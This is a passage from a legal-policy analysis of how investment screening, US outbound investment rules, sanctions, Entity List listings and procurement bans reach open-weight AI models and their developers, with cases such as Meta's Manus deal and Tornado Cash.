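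Given these arguments, officials are very unlikely to call in an ordinary download, but the download could still fall within the Act. A minister worried about a powerful model might even try to call in its planned release, since the power extends to trigger events "in progress or contemplation". That would be a strained use of a law about acquisitions, but the wording doesn't plainly rule it out, and there seems to be no court decision on the point.

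The Act is much easier to apply when a developer gives one user rights or access that the public doesn't have. Some companies publish code under a licence that makes users share their changes, then sell a separate licence without that condition. The buyer can use the code "to a greater extent" than before, so the sale appears to be a trigger event. The same is true if a London laboratory licenses unpublished model weights to a foreign partner for testing before an open release.

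The Russell Group note concludes that advice and mentoring do not amount to acquiring a right or interest. By the same reasoning, hiring the laboratory's engineers probably does not either, unless they also bring rights in the code.

### The new EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has no equivalent of the British asset power. A foreign investment must create or maintain a lasting, direct link between the investor and a business established in a member state. The investor must provide capital to the business and gain effective participation in its management or control. Downloading a French model from California meets none of these conditions.

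Member states must require prior approval for foreign investments in businesses that research or develop either of two kinds of AI technology:

1. technology for general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications;
2. technology for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", or systems based on them.

Both terms come from the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the former US control on weights. The first category is ambiguous because "suitable for the development of space or defence application" could describe only the systems or both the systems and the models. If it describes only the systems, the category would include every general-purpose model, even one with no obvious military use.

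Under the EU regulation, publishing a model does not take its developer out of either category. A Paris company that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model is still developing one, so a qualifying foreign investment in it will need approval. In the United States, published weights can't make their developer a TID business. The EU regulation takes a similar approach only in its separate category for companies that develop, produce or sell items on the EU dual-use list, because that list leaves out most public-domain software.

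It would be harder to decide in Paris than in Denver whether the Seoul fund's 8 per cent stake and board seat are subject to screening. The regulation excludes purely financial stakes, but effective participation can exist without control, for example through shareholdings, contracts or "significant board representation". It is unclear whether one seat out of seven is significant. Member states can set their own voting thresholds, so the answer may depend on national law.

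The fund could avoid the EU-wide approval requirement by forking the model and setting up its own company in Berlin. Under the regulation, this is a greenfield investment, and member states decide whether to screen it. If the fund only licensed private tools from the Paris company, it would probably not have made an investment, though officials could consider whether a contract gave it real influence over the company's decisions.

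The regulation will apply from January 2028 and will not cover investments completed before that date. Until then, whether a deal needs approval depends on existing national screening laws. Once the regulation applies, national authorities must have at least 24 months after completion to examine a deal that needed approval but was not filed in time, and at least 15 months to examine a deal that fell within a national screening law but did not need prior approval.

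### Meta's purchase of Manus

Investment screening can reverse the purchase of a software company, as it did in 2026 when China ordered the American company Meta to undo its takeover of Manus. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. It then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after a funding round led by the American firm Benchmark. Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

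Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported that the regulators included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the commerce ministry and the antitrust authority. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. Small (2026) reported in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that officials had been investigating whether the deal broke export control and technology transfer rules.

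In the end the authorities used investment law. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to cancel the acquisition. Meta maintained that the deal fully complied with the law. The NDRC's statement was brief, so it is hard to tell which of Manus's ties to China mattered most. Being based in Singapore clearly did not protect the company, and the founders' presence in China gave officials leverage.

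Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. A person familiar with the thinking behind China's order told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning because a completed deal is hard to unwind, The Decoder reported. But by 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would return to operating independently. It planned to delete user data generated after 29 December 2025 and to tell affected users to make backups, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the outcome a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal.

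During the same months, Meta could have downloaded the open weights of leading Chinese models without asking the NDRC, but that would not have given it the Manus team, its private code or its customers, who were already paying at an annual rate of $100 million eight months after the product's launch. The NDRC could order Meta to give up the company, but it had no practical way to take back what Meta's engineers had learned while Meta owned it.

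## Do outbound investment rules cover developers of open models?

American outbound investment rules cover many deals with Chinese developers of open models, because the rules apply to the investment and make no exception for developers that give their models away. Downloading a model is not an investment, so Americans who only do that have nothing to report. How the current rule treats a deal usually depends on how much computation the developer used for training. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed dropping that test and banning nearly all private American investment in Chinese AI companies.

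### Which deals does the rule cover?

The current rule, part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, puts duties on "US persons". According to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), these are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent must take reasonable steps to stop it from making banned investments and report its notifiable ones. An American on the investment committee of a London fund may not vote for a deal that the rule would ban for a US investor, though the fund can go ahead if she takes no part.

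U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) gives six kinds of covered transaction:

1. buying shares, or an interest that can turn into shares;
2. lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits, a right to appoint directors or something similar;
3. converting an earlier interest into shares;
4. acquiring or developing operations or other assets in China that will lead to sensitive work there;
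5. entering a joint venture with a Chinese person to do such work;
6. investing as a limited partner in a foreign fund that is likely to back Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, if the fund then makes a covered investment.

The other party must generally be a "covered foreign person", which usually means a Chinese person or company doing a kind of work the rule specifies. A company registered elsewhere counts as Chinese if Chinese persons own at least half of it. A holding company can also be covered if more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from covered Chinese companies it has a stake in.

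An investor can make a notifiable deal but must tell the Treasury Department within 30 days of completing it. These duties depend on what the investor knew or could have learned through a reasonable inquiry. The Treasury does not publish a list of covered companies, so each investor has to investigate its target.

The rules also apply to small deals. The Treasury imposed its first penalty on 7 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Amidi, the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, had to pay $200,000 because a Chinese fund it controlled had invested about $90,000 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that makes AI for robots, without filing the required notification. The Treasury found the deal through its own market monitoring.

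It is hard to tell how many other investors have failed to notify. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) estimated from past data that at least 106 deals a year might be covered. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Investors may have avoided China or used an exception, and some of the estimated deals would now be banned.

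### The AI tests

Sections 850.217 and 850.224 set out the tests for AI developers. Meeting any one of them is enough.

| Test | Notifiable | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The developer designs the system for such a use, without meeting the test for a ban | The developer designs the system only for such a use, or intends it to be used that way |
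| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | The developer intends such a use | No separate ban |
| Computation used in training | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences |

The end-use tests do not fit open models well. Anyone, including an army, can download a general-purpose model, but the tests concern what the developer designed or intended. A lab that publishes a chatbot without any military purpose doesn't meet the military test just because a soldier later uses it to plan a raid.

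Computation therefore matters more for most open developers, and the notification threshold of 10^23 operations is low. At the usual six operations per weight per token, a model with 7 billion weights passes it after about 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That model alone would make buying a private stake in DeepSeek notifiable. The largest Chinese training runs, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, are above the threshold for a ban.

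A deal that would otherwise only require notification is also banned if the target is on certain government lists, including the Entity List. Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, has been on the Entity List since January 2025.

The Treasury Department adds up the computation used to produce a model's components. When a developer combines several pre-trained models, the Treasury counts the training of all of them, and when a developer transfers knowledge from one model to another, it counts the training of both. Under BIS's repealed control on model weights, a published model's training did not count when a developer used that model's output as training data, but the Treasury's guidance has no such exception.

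An American open release could therefore affect investments in Chinese companies. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it published in 2024. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou substantially modifies that model and sells the result. The Treasury's guidance does not specifically mention fine-tuning, but its approach suggests that Meta's training would count toward the start-up's total. The rules would then ban American investment in the start-up, even if the start-up's own training run cost only a few thousand dollars.

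### Why doesn't publishing the model help?

The rule's purpose explains why it has no exception for open developers. A lab that publishes its models gains as much as any other from the prestige, advice and contacts that come with American investment, and can use them to build its next model.

Americans can use whatever the lab publishes, which is an argument for letting them invest, but the lab's engineers keep the experience of building the model, and the lab can stop publishing whenever it likes. A better objection to restricting investment is that other investors may take the Americans' place. The Treasury conceded in 2024 that this could happen, and said it could not reliably measure the effect.

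Openness may make a deal riskier for the investor. Developers of open models often publish the number of weights and training tokens in a technical report, and anyone can use those figures to estimate the training compute. An investor would then find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know the model was above a threshold, whereas an investor in a lab that doesn't publish these figures might have to rely on the company's answers.

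### Using a model without investing in its developer

Suppose a Chinese lab publishes all its models. American dealings with it would have these results, assuming that nobody has arranged them to evade the rule:

| What an American does | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the lab's weights and builds a product on them | Not an investment | Not an investment |
| Contributes code to the lab's public repository | Not an investment | Not an investment |
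| Publishes an American model that the lab can use | Not an investment | Not an investment |
| Gives the lab a grant with no shares, repayment or control attached | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Buys 5 per cent of the lab privately, when its largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations | Notifiable | Banned |
| Makes the same purchase when the largest model took 2 × 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
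| Buys the lab's shares on a stock exchange, with no special rights | Excepted | Excepted |

The grant could pay for the same chips as a share purchase, but it doesn't give the donor any of the interests the rule lists. An American engineer can also work for the lab, because the rule does not restrict employment at companies that receive covered investments.

The stock-exchange exception matters because some leading developers of open models are now public companies. Z.ai's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, so an American can buy them there even though a private stake would be banned. The exception does not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders, according to McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*.

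Exchanging code through a public repository is not a joint venture in any ordinary sense, but an agreement between two companies to build an open model together is harder to classify. If an American company and a Chinese lab share a project's costs, management and revenue, the project may be a joint venture, whether or not they publish the finished weights.

### Is building on an open model "development"?

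Many Chinese companies download a large model, adapt it and sell a product that runs on it, instead of training their own. An American investor in such a company has to decide whether the company "develops" an AI system.

The rule's definition of an AI system includes any application that runs partly on a model. According to the Treasury Department, development includes designing such a system and making "substantive modifications" to someone else's model, such as removing its safeguards. Simply buying an AI product is not development.

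Under the Treasury's rules, a company does not become a covered foreign person merely by customising, configuring or fine-tuning another party's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is itself sensitive, such as military work or mass surveillance. "Non-commercial" seems to mean that the company does not sell or license the result. An insurer in Shanghai that fine-tuned Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, to sort its own claims could therefore probably rely on this allowance, even though it is a business.

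The allowance does little to help a company that builds products on open weights. It plainly does not cover a start-up that sells a fine-tuned medical chatbot to hospitals. It would also be less clear whether it covers the insurer if customers could talk to the insurer's model, since the use would no longer be strictly internal.

Publishing the adapted model for free probably also takes a company outside the allowance, because an open licence still counts as a licence and a model that anyone can download is not for internal use. A company could therefore be better off keeping its fine-tuned model private, whereas under US export law it could be better off publishing it. Under the current rule, though, losing the allowance only means that the company may be a developer. An investment is covered only if the company's model also meets one of the end-use or computation tests.

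### Benchmark's investment in Manus

The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025, when the start-up still had its core team in China. The next month, Semafor reported that the Treasury was examining the deal. Manus ran its agent on Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, and had not trained a large model from scratch.

Benchmark could therefore argue that Manus only built an application on other companies' models. But the application is an AI system under the rule's definition, and Manus designed it and sold it to the public, so the allowance for internal use did not apply. It is less certain that the agent met the computation test, because the guidance does not settle whether an application that sends requests to Claude is a "combination" of models. If the Treasury treated it as one, the training behind Claude and Qwen would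 count, and the total would easily pass 10^23 operations. Otherwise, the result would depend on how much training went into Manus's own versions of Qwen.

Benchmark could also have argued that Manus was not Chinese. Registration outside China would not have been enough, because a company still counts as Chinese if its headquarters or principal place of business is in China, or if Chinese citizens own at least half of it.

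Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), a research note on the Treasury's proposal, reports that officials struggled to justify their review after Manus moved to Singapore. The move may have made the case harder to pursue, but it should not have changed the legal answer, since the rule generally depends on the facts at the time an investor completes a deal. The Treasury issued its first penalty under the rule 18 months after Benchmark's investment, against a different investor.

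### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The outbound investment program was based on a 2023 executive order until 18 December 2025, when Congress put it into statute by enacting the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defence bill. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, and hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered technologies. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the Act had no immediate effect, because the Treasury first had to write new regulations.

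The Treasury proposed new rules on 22 October 2026 and is accepting comments until 7 December. The Act calls for final rules by 13 March 2027. Until those take effect, investors must follow part 850, including its computation thresholds.

The proposal would make the current rule much simpler for AI by banning covered investments in any covered foreign person that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that no single measure or threshold is enough to identify advanced models and that end uses have become harder to separate. BIS also abandoned its computation threshold for model weights in November, but it repealed the control instead of extending it to every model.

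The Treasury chose the flat ban, which the COINS Act did not require. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that Congress let the Treasury set technical limits for both banned and notifiable AI investments. The Treasury could therefore restore some thresholds in the final rule without new legislation.

The proposal would affect companies that build on open weights more than it would affect the large labs, many of which are already above a threshold. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) says it would cover companies that "enhance or extend" a third party's model, for example by building the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen adds such software to a small open model trained with 10^22 operations and sells it to shops. Today,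 an American can invest in the start-up without notifying Treasury, as long as it meets none of the end-use tests. The proposal would ban private investments in it.

According to Holland & Knight, the only express exclusion for AI covers off-the-shelf systems that a company uses "strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes", including by fine-tuning them. Developers of open models therefore have no exclusion of their own. The limits of the exclusion would also matter more than they do now, because no computation test would exempt small projects that fell outside it. The term "off-the-shelf" probably includes published weights, but a company that has heavily retrained an open model may struggle to describe it that way.

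The proposal would also weaken Benchmark's two arguments. Manus built an agent on other companies' models, which is close to the proposal's own example of development. Its location would also be less of an obstacle to coverage, because a company's principal place of business would include the place where it carries out its main activities, and a company under Chinese "direction or control" could be covered wherever it was registered. Rhodium Group thinks the wider definition is probably meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case.

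None of this would make an open release an investment, but some commercial agreements might be covered. The proposal would cover joint ventures even if the partners formed no new company, so a contract to develop an open model together might count as one. It would also exempt some contracts that are secondary to a covered deal, but not contracts to transfer technology or technical knowledge. Lacking that exemption would not by itself make a contract a covered transaction, and the National Law Review reports that licensing and consulting contracts would generally stay outside the program. The Treasury has asked for comments on what "contractual arrangements" should mean, so the final rule may be clearer.

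### The EU's review

On 15 January 2025, the European Commission recommended that member states review outbound investments made since the start of 2021. The review was to cover acquisitions, transfers of assets, new operations, joint ventures and venture capital. Member states were due to report their findings by the end of June 2026, so that the Commission could decide whether further action was needed to address the risks.

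Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the EU began considering its own outbound investment program in 2025. No binding EU rule seems to have followed. The EU's recommendation does not require investors to notify anyone.

Like the American rule, the review is about deals in a field of technology, so an investment in a Chinese lab would be relevant whether or not the lab published its models. A public release by a French developer does not fit any of the listed kinds of deal. A French fund can buy a private stake in DeepSeek without breaking any EU outbound rule, but any American with a say in the fund's decisions must stay out of this one if American law would ban the investment.

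## Which other laws can reach an open release or the people who use it?

Several American laws can restrict an open release without treating it as an export or an investment. They apply to the people who wrote the software, the help they get, or the use of the software inside the United States, so publishing the code offers much less protection from them. Sanctions are the broadest, although Congress has exempted some published information.

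### Sanctions and published information

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the President has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Act allows the government to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of blocked persons, and Americans may not deal in their property. Sanctions orders also generally forbid providing services to a blocked person or accepting services from them, so even an unpaid volunteer can break sanctions law.

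Congress narrowed the President's power under IEEPA in 1988 and again in 1994. The President may not use the act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, but not software. The exemption does not cover material whose export the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. OFAC applies the exemption only to material that already exists in full, not to paying a sanctioned author to write or substantially alter something. OFAC's Iran regulations also exclude software subject to the EAR from the exemption.

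Published source code has a good claim to IEEPA's exemption for informational materials because it already exists, it is outside the EAR, and people read it. The claim is weaker for model weights, which nobody reads. In 2020 two federal judges found that a ban on TikTok under IEEPA probably breached the exemption, but they were considering the videos and messages that users exchange, not the app's code. No court seems to have decided whether open-source software is informational material.

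### Tornado Cash

In the main case on sanctions and open-source code, the court did not answer that question and based its ruling on the meaning of "property". The case concerned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer". Users deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different account, which hides the link between the two accounts. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up control of at least twenty of these contracts, so nobody can now change or delete them.

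OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The listing named the website and dozens of blockchain addresses, including those of the unchangeable contracts. Programmers worried that even sharing the code might now be illegal. OFAC then said in published guidance that Americans could copy the code, post it online and discuss it, provided they did not carry out a prohibited transaction with Tornado Cash. EFF (2023), a digital-rights group that had raised the issue with OFAC, said the guidance settled some of its most serious concerns but not all of them.

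Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) holds that property must be ownable, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can change, remove or stop others from using. The Treasury argued that its definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature". The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and these programs have no second party. It also considered the programs tools for providing a service, not services themselves.

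The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the list, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). It presented the removal as a use of its discretion. The notice from OFAC (2025) kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on the list under the North Korea sanctions. The criminal case against another developer, Roman Storm, continued, and in August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the sanctions charge.

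The Tornado Cash ruling offers little protection to most open-source developers, although Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) calls the outcome a major win for them. The court distinguished the unchangeable contracts from ones that somebody still controls, and it noted that copyrights and patents can be owned. An ordinary open-source project has copyright holders, and somebody can edit or delete its official repository. The court also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, and the users had dropped their free-speech claims before the appeal.

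If OFAC blocked a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models, an American using one of them would be relying on a licence from the laboratory, which would make it hard to argue that the laboratory has no interest in the property. The American could reply that the weights are informational material, or that nobody can hold copyright in computer-generated numbers. Both replies are plausible, but a company with a lot to lose would probably ask OFAC for a licence or switch to another model.

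### The Linux maintainers

Sanctions can also affect a project through its contributors, even when its code is free to all. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, has a public file listing the maintainers who review changes to each part of the code. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, removed about a dozen names from the file, most of them with Russian email addresses. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said the maintainers could return if they supplied sufficient documentation.

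Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, then explained that under the legal advice, people could not be maintainers if their employer was on OFAC's list, was subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or was owned or controlled by a listed company. The advice therefore concerned employers, not Russian nationality, although many contributors had thought otherwise after the short original note.

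Sanctions law applies here because maintaining software involves an exchange of services, in which a maintainer reviews other people's work and receives help in return. Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman both work for the Linux Foundation, which is American. In guidance from January 2025, the foundation treats two-way exchanges, such as discussing with a sanctioned contributor how to improve a patch, as riskier than one-way ones, such as reading public code.

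The Russian developers lost their official role, but they can still download, change and run each new version of the kernel. The project can withhold only its cooperation, which matters more for a kernel that thousands of people update continually than for model weights that a developer releases once.

### When the developer is on the Entity List

BIS's Entity List is much narrower than OFAC's list. It restricts what people send to a listed company, but does not forbid paying the company, hiring its staff or using its products. Anyone who sends a listed company such as Z.ai an item subject to the EAR needs a licence, even if the item is EAR99 software that could otherwise be sent to China without one.

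Z.ai's listing doesn't forbid an American from downloading its GLM weights, because the downloader sends Z.ai only a request for a file. The listing also doesn't stop Z.ai from downloading American open-source software, because published software is not subject to the EAR. Huawei, for example, kept building phones on the public version of Android after BIS listed it in May 2019, but it could not get Google's own apps for its new models.

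The risk comes from everything around the download. National Law Review warns companies that the way they interact with a Chinese model such as GLM or DeepSeek can itself create a risk of violating export rules. The differences are easiest to see by comparing the Entity List with full blocking sanctions:

| What an American does | If the developer is on the Entity List | If OFAC has blocked the developer |
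|---|---|---|
| Downloads its public weights | Not forbidden | Unsettled |
| Runs a copy already downloaded | Not forbidden | Unsettled |
| Posts a bug fix publicly | Outside the EAR | Probably allowed, unless it amounts to a service for the developer |
| Emails the developer an unpublished fix | Licence needed | Forbidden without a licence |
| Pays to use the developer's API | Payment allowed, but the prompts may need a licence | Forbidden without a licence |

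The last row is the easiest to overlook. A programmer who pastes her company's private source code into a chatbot on Z.ai's servers is sending unpublished software to a company on the Entity List. If she runs the same model on her own computer, the code stays there. An open-weight release can therefore be safer for the user than the developer's own API, at least under export law.

Bug reports raise a similar problem. A private report of a serious flaw may include unpublished code or a technical explanation, and sending it to a listed developer could need a licence. But a report that a model crashes on start-up contains no controlled information, and posting a fix in a public repository is publication, even if the developer owns the repository.

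The EAR forbid people from using or servicing an item that they know was exported illegally, but this ban probably does not cover published model weights that were trained on such an item, because the weights are outside the EAR. For example, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's models and on export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. If the allegation is true, the ban would apply to the chips but probably not to Kimi K3's published weights.

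### Helping foreign weapons and intelligence programmes

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do, whatever items are involved. Without a licence, a US person may not "support" certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, or the military-intelligence bodies of countries that include China, Russia and Iran. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist those activities. It also includes sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another for such a use.

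The section seems to have no general exemption for published software, and the phrase "not subject to the EAR", read literally, would include it. In practice, an ordinary public release is still safe, because a developer who posts a model from Ohio is not shipping it between foreign countries, and because the section, like the end-use controls, depends on what the developer knows.

In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military-intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama weights. Nothing suggests that Meta knew about the project when it released the model, so the release itself would not have been support. But an American engineer who knowingly helped adapt Llama for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would need a licence for that work, even if every file she used was public.

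This part of the rule covers military intelligence, not armed forces in general. Helping a Chinese army unit manage its warehouses with an open model might fall outside it, though other rules would apply to sending the unit unpublished software. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the restrictions on US persons to ordinary militaries and some security services.

### Threats over distillation

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers of open models with both kinds of listing over distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and Alibaba had released Qwen 3.8 Max. On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and that the government could impose sanctions for the theft, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over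 Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. He also suggested that companies using Chinese models might have to tell their customers.

He was more specific the next day in a post on X, which Güldoğan (2026) quotes in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*. He wrote that the administration supported open-source AI but that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

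It is harder to say when distillation does amount to theft. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, notes that the practice is legal and common outside China too. American law already allows sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets, but an answer that a model gives to any paying customer is hard to treat as a trade secret. Sanctions would be easier to justify for extracting the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract such reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has denied that K3's improvements came from distillation and credits changes in the model's architecture.

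BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. It would not need to prove theft, which makes a listing the easier legal option. A listing would also affect Moonshot's American users less, because they could keep downloading its models.

Neither threat seems to have led to a listing so far. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive distillation. In a mid-October newsletter article, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, CTB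 with Zhou Zhou (2026) found that the government had neither put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. In November, the Commerce Department answered questions from Reuters by pointing to officials' earlier statements.

AI companies have acted more quickly. Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to intervene.

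The strongest government action since July has been on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed its November rule on data centres, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators that already supply covered computing power must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA cites reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule may therefore slow future Chinese open releases considerably, without making it illegal to use them.

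### Restricting use inside the United States

The Commerce Department could reach American users more directly under a 2019 executive order, also based on IEEPA. The order lets it ban or set conditions on dealings in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. These dealings can include importing, installing or using the technology. Commerce first used this power against a company in June 2024, when it barred the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. It did not penalise people who kept using their existing copies.

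A Chinese AI model could be such a technology, and Commerce could use this power whether or not the model is subject to the EAR. Commerce would be most effective if it targeted the American websites and cloud companies that host the weights, since checking individual laptops would be impractical. But because the order rests on IEEPA, it has the same legal weaknesses as sanctions. A host could argue that published weights are informational material. It could also cite *Van Loon*, because the order covers only property in which a foreign person has an interest.

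Commerce avoided most of this difficulty in its best-known use of the power, a January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars. The rule bars certain software with Chinese or Russian links from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. It excludes open-source software if people can read, change and redistribute all of its source code. The exclusion does not cover code that a company has changed for proprietary purposes and not shared. A carmaker can therefore use a public library to which Chinese programmers have contributed, but not a private Chinese version of it.

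The exclusion would fit open-weight models badly, because weights are not readable source code and many developers keep the training code private. If Commerce copied the wording into an AI rule, a model like Qwen might not qualify, even though its developer gives it away.

Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, it would also cover software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and names developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Both were still proposals in mid-October.

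Section 1651 would also cover "derivative models", those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. This could affect many products, since Qwen alone is the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, according to the National Law Review. An American start-up that fine-tuned Qwen could keep selling to shops and hospitals but not to the Pentagon. The rule might be difficult to enforce against distilled models, since a developer can train on another model's answers without keeping any of its weights.

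A wider ban would face strong opposition. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies backed a letter on 24 July urging policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models, and that nearly 200 start-ups have objected to broad restrictions. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposed a blanket ban but favoured targeted controls based on a model's capabilities and the risk of misuse.

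Congress could enact a general ban without relying on IEEPA. It passed a law against TikTok in 2024, after the courts had blocked the earlier attempt, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that month to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The bill could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights illegal, but Congress has not passed it.

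## What can still cross borders freely, and could the gap be closed?

How freely an AI model can cross a border depends more on the route it takes than on the model itself. Developers have at least six routes, and American and Chinese rules treat several of them differently.

### One model, six routes

Suppose a developer trained a hypothetical model with 2.5 trillion parameters using 3 × 10^26 operations, which is about 20 trillion tokens of training if every parameter is used on every token. BIS's repealed control would have covered the model's weights while they were private, and the model meets two of China's three proposed size tests. In this example, the developer used no important or core data, no other American control-list entry covers the model, and nobody involved is on a restricted list.

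The middle column covers an American developer and the right-hand column a Chinese one. "Clear" means a rule or official guidance gives the answer, "probable" means the answer is an inference, and "unsettled" means a good lawyer could argue either way. The answers for the Chinese developer also depend on MOFCOM adopting its draft unchanged.

| Route | Current US rules | China's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
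| A foreign fund buys 8 per cent and a board seat | No export; CFIUS can review the deal only if the company's data, infrastructure role or other technology makes it a TID business (probable) | No technology export unless the owner or actual controller changes (probable) |
| A company in Munich licenses the weights privately | Export, normally without a licence (clear) | Export, with an ordinary licence (clear) |
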